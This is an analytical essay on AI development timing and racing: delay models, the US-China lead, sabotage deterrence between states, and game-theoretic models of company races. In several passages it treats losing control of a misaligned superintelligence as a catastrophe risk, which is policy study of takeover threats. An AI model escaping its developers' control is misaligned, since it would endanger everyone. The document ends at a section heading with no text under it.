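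Modest changes in what people value can alter these answers a great deal. For the 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years, because the distant centuries that superintelligence might give people count for less. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. The best date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people generally gain from an earlier launch, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls such arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

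Bostrom leaves future generations out, and stresses that they would matter to an overall judgement. If they count, ordinary deaths matter much less to the timing, because humanity survives them. The main drawback of waiting becomes the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021) studied this case in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In his model, it is best to launch once the background danger of waiting longer outweighs the gain in safety. Suppose the background danger is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from launching starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is under 1 per cent instead of 19. A larger background danger would shorten the delay. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that it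 would be rational for selfish people to accept even more.

All these calculations assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then test that system and use it in their own work. He supposes that very rapid progress would last for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, before the easier problems ran out. He therefore advises moving quickly to AGI and pausing just before full deployment, typically for months or a few years.

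Gan's basic model instead favours pausing early, because the earliest months are worth the most. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he tests what would change this, using a year-long pause in which the developer moves its capability compute into safety research. Pausing at the start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. If half of what researchers learn ceases to apply to later models, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is almost zero. A late pause is noticeably better only when both are true. Starting in month 9.2 then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 per cent, while starting immediately cuts it to 30 per cent. Whether the developer pauses matters far more than exactly when, unless it waits until the last few weeks.

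The two also differ over how dangerous it is to hold a powerful system while studying it. In most of Bostrom's calculations, a system threatens everyone's lives only when someone launches it. He also tries doubling the ordinary death rate once AGI is possible, which shortens the best pause somewhat. Gan counts a hazard for every month the system exists. Gan's assumption looks closer to how developers work, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing.

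## The case for racing

When there are rivals, waiting also risks letting one of them build superintelligence first. This danger is central to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought the survival of the free world would be at stake. He also thought speed could help safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. In his view, a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but a lead of one or two months would not. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position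 of strength.

The case for racing has four premises: that a rival will build the technology anyway, that whoever gets it first gains a lasting advantage, that it matters who gets it first, and that a country can later use its lead to work on safety.

US officials mostly stress the first three. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the plan's primary goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". President Trump said in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026). Earlier that year he had put off signing an order on AI because it might hurt American competitiveness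 with China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order that asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, according to an article republished by Senator Banks's office (2026).

Investors and company leaders also argue that America must stay ahead of China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained about new American regulations and said that China was going to win. He then softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America must win by "racing ahead", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). In August 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Both men's companies profit from fast development,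 which is a good reason to check how close China is. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat.

### The size of the American lead

Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. A PolitiFact fact check from January, *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), collected similar estimates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the gap at six months, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would match each new best American model in six to 18 months.

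Other figures make the lead look tiny, but a small difference in score can take months to close. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model performed only 2.7 per cent better than the best Chinese one, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by eight points since January 2026. That gap is about 5 per cent of a leading model's score, but it represents about four months of progress.

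In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. A week after the release, British and American government testers found that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. K3 never took full control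 of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

Hacking matters more than web design in a contest over national security, so the lead was still substantial in the area the racers care about most. But K3 did finish the network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable American models. These comparisons may also understate the lead because they cover only released models. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, note that AI companies seem to use their best models in-house for weeks or months before releasing them.

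Part of the United States' lead comes from having more and better AI chips and restricting their export to China. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. But the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and at one point let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

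Rivals can shrink the lead by copying models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran distillation campaigns against its models, involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's K3 is so much weaker at hacking. Theft would be worse, because a rival with a stolen model could catch up immediately if it had the skill and chips to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. Reaching level five would take much longer than a few months.

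The decision whether to slow down depends less on the present gap between American and Chinese AI than on how that gap would change afterwards. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate the progress China can make with its own chips, talent and data from the progress it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If American work supplied half of China's progress, an eight-month lead would last 16 months after a complete American stop instead of eight.

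### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line. The space race's finish line was the Moon, but competition in AI will continue after any particular model appears. Countries with the means to build a new weapon have usually copied it quickly. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want that should say so.

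Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader who speeds up helps its followers speed up too. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, but Arbel and Tokson say these depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that is hard to copy. A supporter of racing could point out that AI depends on advanced chips, so part of America's lead is durable for the same reason.

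Racers also expect recursive self-improvement to widen a lead faster than rivals can close it by copying. Arbel and Tokson reply that research normally brings diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that a rival would start to catch up once its own systems could improve themselves. They wrote in May 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. At double speed, an eight-month gap equals 16 months of progress at the earlier pace. If the takeoff period lasts 18 months, a rival eight months behind will be only at month 10 when the leader finishes. A lead could therefore be very valuable for a few months even if it didn't last.

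It is less clear whether this would be enough to dominate another great power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country with level 30 AI might overwhelm one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Factories would still have to build the drones and other weapons that a better AI designed. Much of China's nuclear arsenal is not on any network, which makes it hard to disable by hacking, although some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rapid self-improvement also makes the leading country more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country has the advantage.

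### Whether China is racing, and whether it matters who wins

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little sign of a real race. Governments were investing little in frontier models, talent still moved between countries, and developers gave away many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues found in October 2026 that AI development still lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story that China was racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to America. The release of Kimi K3 fits their view, since a government seeking a secret weapon would be unlikely to let a company publish its best model.

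But the argument for racing doesn't depend on a Chinese government programme. Chinese companies that keep improving their models for commercial reasons can still catch up with America if it stops. Overtaking it would be harder, because they would have less to copy.

Racing could bring about what the racers fear. If each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, both end up less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They think no actual rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back.

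Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might let an authoritarian government rule permanently. They add that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, and that a misaligned system could kill everyone whichever country built it. The choice depends on how bad each outcome is and how much racing changes its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 30 to 10 per cent but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 20 per cent. Racing then makes sense only if domination would be at least half as bad as losing control. If American racing also led China to race harder, the chance of domination would fall by less and the chance of losing control would rise by more.

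Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment implies that he thinks losing control of AI is unlikely, or that losing to China is nearly as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could come to reason like those in the Cold War who said "Better dead than Red," meaning that defeat would be worse than nuclear war.

### Sabotage between states

A country that expected to lose the race might attack before it was over. The warning about "Better dead than Red" comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper proposes using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent, and calls the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would disable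 the project by covert sabotage or open cyberattack, and would bomb its data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much reason to pursue superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such threats would cost a state less than a race and be less likely to fail.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that deterrence could buy time for safety research but not hold permanently. As chips and training methods improve, developers will at some point no longer need a large data centre that an enemy can find and hit. If cyber defences improve too, missiles may become the only credible threat. Deterrence also requires both sides to believe in it and to judge each other's progress correctly. A country that wrongly suspected a secret training run might fire missiles at a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether deterrence is more dangerous than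 a race, which also risks war.

The same threat is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then accept American terms or be overthrown with acceptable losses. They think China might hold back, because its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because it is dangerous to bomb a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would be alarming. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. A bigger American lead might even make an attack more tempting by leaving China no other way to catch up.

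### The economic stakes

Stanford's index puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. It estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. If AI-dependent shares fell by 30 per cent and all others held steady, the whole market would fall by 12 per cent. During a long pause, companies' chips would also lose value while they waited for better models to sell, and people would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits.

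The design of a slowdown determines how much of this it would endanger. If a government limited only the use of AI to build better AI, companies could keep selling their existing models and put more staff and chips into serving customers. Fist and Khan argue that such a limit need not slow innovation overall, because the same people and computers could spread AI to other fields. They contrast this with a proposed ban on new data centres, which would hold back useful applications along with AI research. But investors have bought shares partly because they expect better models, so even a narrow limit could lower share prices.

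Racing may not protect these investments either. Arbel and Tokson note that AI has few of the network effects that tie people to a social network or an operating system. Customers can switch to a cheaper or better model. That weakens the case for doing whatever it takes to be first, but it also means that an American company that slowed down alone could quickly lose customers. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general text comparison and cost 40 per cent less. Supporters of racing also think network effects will appear at a larger scale. The Action Plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, and Huang wants American companies to win over developers worldwide for the same reason.

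### Spending the lead early or late

Some people who want an international slowdown oppose an early one by the United States alone. They argue that a country needs its lead most when AI is close to surpassing humans. If no foreign rival is close behind at that point, a government that becomes worried can hold back its own companies fairly easily. If a rival is only weeks behind, the government will have to be much surer of the danger before it acts. An early slowdown uses up the lead while models are still fairly weak, and if no agreement with China follows, the most dangerous stage becomes a close race. On this view, giving up the lead before others agree to slow down would be a mistake, just as it would be for NATO to scrap its nuclear weapons before Russia and China agree to disarm.

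Suppose that at full speed the United States would reach the critical stage in 18 months and China in 26. The United States could use its eight spare months to slow down now, or race until month 17 and slow down then. Either way, it has 26 months before China arrives, but racing first lets researchers spend the spare months studying stronger models. It also keeps those months in reserve in case safety work proves harder than expected, and avoids wasting them if an agreement later makes a lone slowdown unnecessary.

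The total spare time changes only if America's pace affects China's. If racing gave Chinese companies more to copy or alarmed their government into spending more, China might arrive in month 22, and the United States would lose half its spare time. The United States would gain time if its slowdown left China with less to copy, or if China felt less threatened and slowed down too. Those who want to save the lead accept that a leader's slowdown delays its followers somewhat, but they expect the gap to shrink and most of the delay to come early, when delay is worth less.

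How much less is uncertain. In Gan's single-developer model, a late pause beat an early one by only a few percentage points, even on assumptions that favoured waiting. Racing first also shortens the time safety researchers have with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, that time is halved.

A lead kept for later can also disappear before anyone uses it. The United States has never deliberately slowed down, yet its lead on Epoch AI's index has been as small as four months, and one successful theft could erase it. Using the lead also requires someone willing and able to stop when the time comes. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. American companies compete closely with one another, so the first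 to use the country's lead for safety would fall behind its domestic rivals unless a common rule bound them too.

The difference between slowing early and slowing late has also narrowed. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, anyone who wanted to save the lead until then should be preparing to use it to slow down within about a year.

Fist and Khan recommend both extending the American lead and preparing to slow AI research if it becomes too dangerous. A reader of their essay objected that extending the lead would mean more work on capability, but a country can also widen its lead by holding its rival back. Export controls, a crackdown on distillation and better protection against theft would do this without making American models more powerful. However, export controls in particular could give China another reason to distrust an American offer to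 slow down together.

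## What happens when only one developer slows down

Like a country, a company that slows down alone risks its rivals carrying on without it. Whether this makes slowing down alone pointless depends on how much the companies value each outcome and how the rivals respond.

### Two developers with two choices

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racers' view as a game in which each of two developers either races or holds back. Both developers face the same payoffs, so listing one developer's is enough to describe the game.

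| One developer's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

A developer gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each developer therefore races no matter what it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. The situation is a *prisoner's dilemma* whenever racing alone is best for a developer, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual racing, then holding back alone.

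Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racers get two of these numbers wrong. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is so dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. The first change doesn't affect anyone's best choice, because a developer whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The second change does matter, because a developer whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would then be a reason to race.

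Mutual restraint is more stable if a developer does worse by racing alone than by holding back together with its rival. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each developer does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Grace's game from 2022 had this form when the risk of catastrophe was 50 per cent.

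*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out when the race becomes a stag hunt. Winning is worth *W* to a developer, and losing to the rival costs it the same amount. With probability *p*, the winner loses control of its AI and everyone suffers a loss of *D*. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and if neither does, nothing changes. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is worse than holding back if

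*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, as in the table (*W* = 10, *D* = 90), the race is a stag hunt once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

| One developer's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back, 5% risk | 0 | −14 |
| It races, 5% risk | 5 | −4.5 |
| It holds back, 20% risk | 0 | −26 |
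| It races, 20% risk | −10 | −18 |

A 2025 paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not affect either side's decision, which depends only on the fear of being overtaken. In this game, that is true only when the rival races, because the developer then faces the same chance of disaster whatever it does. If the rival holds back, disaster can happen only if the developer races.

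Even in a stag hunt, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. With the payoffs above, that likelihood must be at least 44 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent, and at least 81 per cent when the risk is 12 per cent, just above the threshold.

The post argues that most heads of Western AI companies think the risk is high enough to make cooperation possible. Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10 per cent or more. But this assumes they count a catastrophe as a loss to humanity. A company that counts only its own profits can lose at most its own value, which makes *D* much smaller relative to *W* and brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

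### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also race by taking fewer safety precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

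A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

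*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes out above 1. Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more, and when capability differs little between teams, so that cutting corners can decide the race. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
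|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. μ and *e* determine whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. More competitors usually add danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

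Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams choose at the same time, but their equations also show what one team could achieve by being careful alone. In the table's top left corner, two teams both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one moves to complete safety and the other doesn't react, the risk falls only from 50 to 44 per cent, because the careful team now wins just one race in eight. If the careful team instead commits first and its rival knows this, the rival can take fewer risks and still win, so its best reply is to raise its own safety level to 0.82. The risk then falls to 12 per cent. The careful team also benefits, because its chance of winning with an AI that works rises from a quarter to a third.

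Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that commitment can help. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed when it has more competitors. According to a summary by their university, UChicago Harris (2026), a company that convincingly commits to slower, safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all the companies better off.

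They also find that above a critical number of companies, every company races even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think an industry-wide rule would relieve a company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

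### Gan's race between three companies

Gan adds rivals to the takeoff model described earlier. Three companies each run their own research on their own chips. Each chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, while its safety share stays fixed. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins commercial leadership, modeled as a prize worth three times as much.

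The company that finishes first doesn't always win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. If two rivals finish together a year behind it, the company wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

Gan asks when a company would accept one more month of delay. Let *V* be the value of a month, the cumulative hazard avoided if every company takes a month longer. With *N* companies, a delay by one of them has three effects on that company:

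- **Less danger:** it avoids only *V*/*N* of cumulative hazard, because its own research causes one *N*th of the total.
- **Later income:** it loses *r*, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25 per cent.
- **Worse odds:** its chance of the prize falls by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). As a proportion of what the company expects to be worth, this costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, here one half.

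The company accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

For three companies, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of this, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The other 0.50 comes from each company ignoring the two thirds of the benefit that goes to its rivals. Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change and the industry counts all the hazard it avoids. It should accept any delay that removes at least 0.25 per cent a month, including many that racing companies would refuse even though all of them would benefit.

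| | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a lottery for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

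The first row is Gan's starting scenario, for which he chose κ so that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research. He therefore shows that the contest must be very decisive if companies race this fast despite such danger, but he doesn't show that the real contest is that decisive. If the contest were half as decisive, his companies would put only 8 per cent of their compute into capability research, and the risk would be 49 per cent.

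The contest's share of the danger is also uncertain. Replacing the contest with a lottery removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of difference in risk between racing and a common rule. But if each company already bore all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 per cent, and the lottery would remove only 27 points. The contest and the companies' disregard for the hazard reinforce each other, because a company that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to every advantage of speed.

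Despite the 75 per cent risk, this race is a prisoner's dilemma. If a company's expected value is 100 when all three race, Gan's payoff formula makes it about 330 when all three follow the common rule, but about 470 for a company that goes back to full speed while the others keep to it. A company that follows the rule while both rivals race is worth about 70. A voluntary promise to follow the rule would therefore not last in Gan's model. Under the LessWrong post's classification, a race this dangerous would be a stag hunt, but Gan's companies lose only their own value in a catastrophe.

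### One company's restraint in Gan's model

Gan finds that if one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent on its own, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction from a common rule at the same level. The proportion is similar for a milder cut. If one company goes down to 10 per cent alone, the risk falls to 68 per cent, while a rule holding all three to 10 per cent would lower it to 52.

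Most of this improvement comes from the company's own slowdown. If the rivals ignored it and stayed at 50 per cent, the risk under the same equations would be 61 per cent. But the company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 per cent.

Rivals may also speed up. When one company slows down, the others have better odds of winning the prize. The contest between them is closer, so a month's head start changes their odds more. But each also expects to be richer, so the same gain in odds matters less compared with what a catastrophe would destroy. Gan shows that with *N* companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business each company keeps, and by speeding up if it is worth less. For three companies the threshold is 3. Gan sets the prize at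 exactly three times each business, so a small slowdown gets no response and only a large one makes rivals slow down. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four it is 8, so a prize three times as large as each business would make rivals speed up.

If one company stopped almost completely, the risk would still fall from 75 per cent to 68 per cent, even if both rivals sped up to the model's limit of 95 per cent. That reduction is a tenth of what a common rule achieves.

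These results depend on Gan's assumption that each company causes a third of the danger. If the danger came only from the most advanced model, a company that stopped would reduce the danger only if its two equally advanced rivals slowed down in response.

The calculations also depend on how dangerous full speed is. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, racing companies accept a delay once it removes 1.7 per cent of the hazard a month. If one company then nearly stopped and its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall to about 18.5 per cent. Under a common rule, it would fall to just under 4 per cent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the hazard each company ignores are enough to make companies race faster than Gan's 50 per cent, even without a contest. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 per cent a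 stable choice. With κ unchanged, companies race at the 95 per cent limit when the takeoff period is 12 months.

Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors and revenue from customers during the takeoff period. That revenue could change how fast companies race and how long they should wait. Companies in the model choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't slow down, watch what happens and then change their minds.

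### If companies published everything

In Gan's model, sharing research can end the race, as a common rule can. If every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, all three build on the same knowledge. No company can get ahead, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does. Extra research by one company brings every company's finish closer and raises the hazard they all share. The company weighs *V*/*N* of extra hazard against *r*/*N* from finishing sooner. The *N*s cancel, so it stops where *V* equals *r*, just as under a common rule.

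A lottery for the prize would have a somewhat smaller effect. Each company would still have its own research and ignore most of the danger it caused, so it would delay only if that reduced the danger by at least 0.75 per cent a month, instead of 0.25.

In practice, a company could delay publication for a few months or withhold its best work, and either would restore some of the competition. Foreign developers would read the findings too, so full publication is unlikely to appeal to anyone who wants to preserve the American lead.

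### Rivals that can see and respond

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

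In the paper's model, two companies advance their technology until they stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. All the danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so a company gains no safety by stopping while its rival continues. But if each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a company would want to stop even if its rival's technology stood still. Either company can then stop, knowing the other will see this and have no reason to continue. Competition still takes them too far. In one of the paper's examples, two rivals go on until the hazard is almost twice the level at which a company with no serious rival would stop.

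Racing until disaster strikes can be a stable outcome if companies learn of each other's decisions too slowly, or if each suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can end the race. The teams in Armstrong's model choose a level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to choose less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, so a company might influence its rival by stopping.

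In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, where full-speed development has a speed of 1, and catastrophe is possible whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival's grows. If both companies keep pace with safety instead of racing, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one slows down, it loses (1 − *g*)α of growth and its rival keeps advancing. The outcome depends on how these losses compare with the hazard of racing:

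- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), slowing down together costs more than it saves, and the companies can't sustain a slowdown.
- Between the two values, racing and slowing down together are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival always races, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

In one example from the middle range, the leader has a small head start, and whether it gains by slowing down depends on what its rival does after catching up. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it keeps racing. If it slows down and the rival catches up and then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. If the rival also slows down once the companies are level, the same equations give the leader 0.370.

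The threat of a new race can keep both companies to a slow pace if each quickly notices when the other speeds up. But a rival can secretly build a lead with unreleased models. In the middle range, a long enough delay between building a model and revealing it makes cooperation impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside the companies.

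### Nothing, a little or a lot

The claim that one company slowing down alone achieves nothing is strongest when the danger comes from the most advanced model and the company has equally advanced rivals that won't respond. When every developer adds its own danger, restraint by one of three achieves a little. In Gan's model, a company that almost stops achieves between a tenth and about a quarter of what a common rule would, and loses a lot by doing so.

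A slowdown by one developer can achieve a lot if rivals follow. To do so, they must be able to see the slowdown, believe that it will continue if they join in, and fear a catastrophe enough to prefer a slower race. Having few competitors helps, which is why the two-team case in *Racing to the Precipice* looks much better than Gan's three-company case. A leading company also has more influence than a follower. These models may understate that influence because they leave out followers that copy the leader and would have less to copy if it slowed down.

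A company can also limit its losses by slowing down for a trial period and speeding up again if nobody else slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader loses 0.005 if the trial fails and gains 0.025 if it works, so the trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 17 per cent. The numbers are invented, and a company with a larger lead would have more to lose while its rival caught up.

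## Anthropic's pause commitment and its fourteen-day wait

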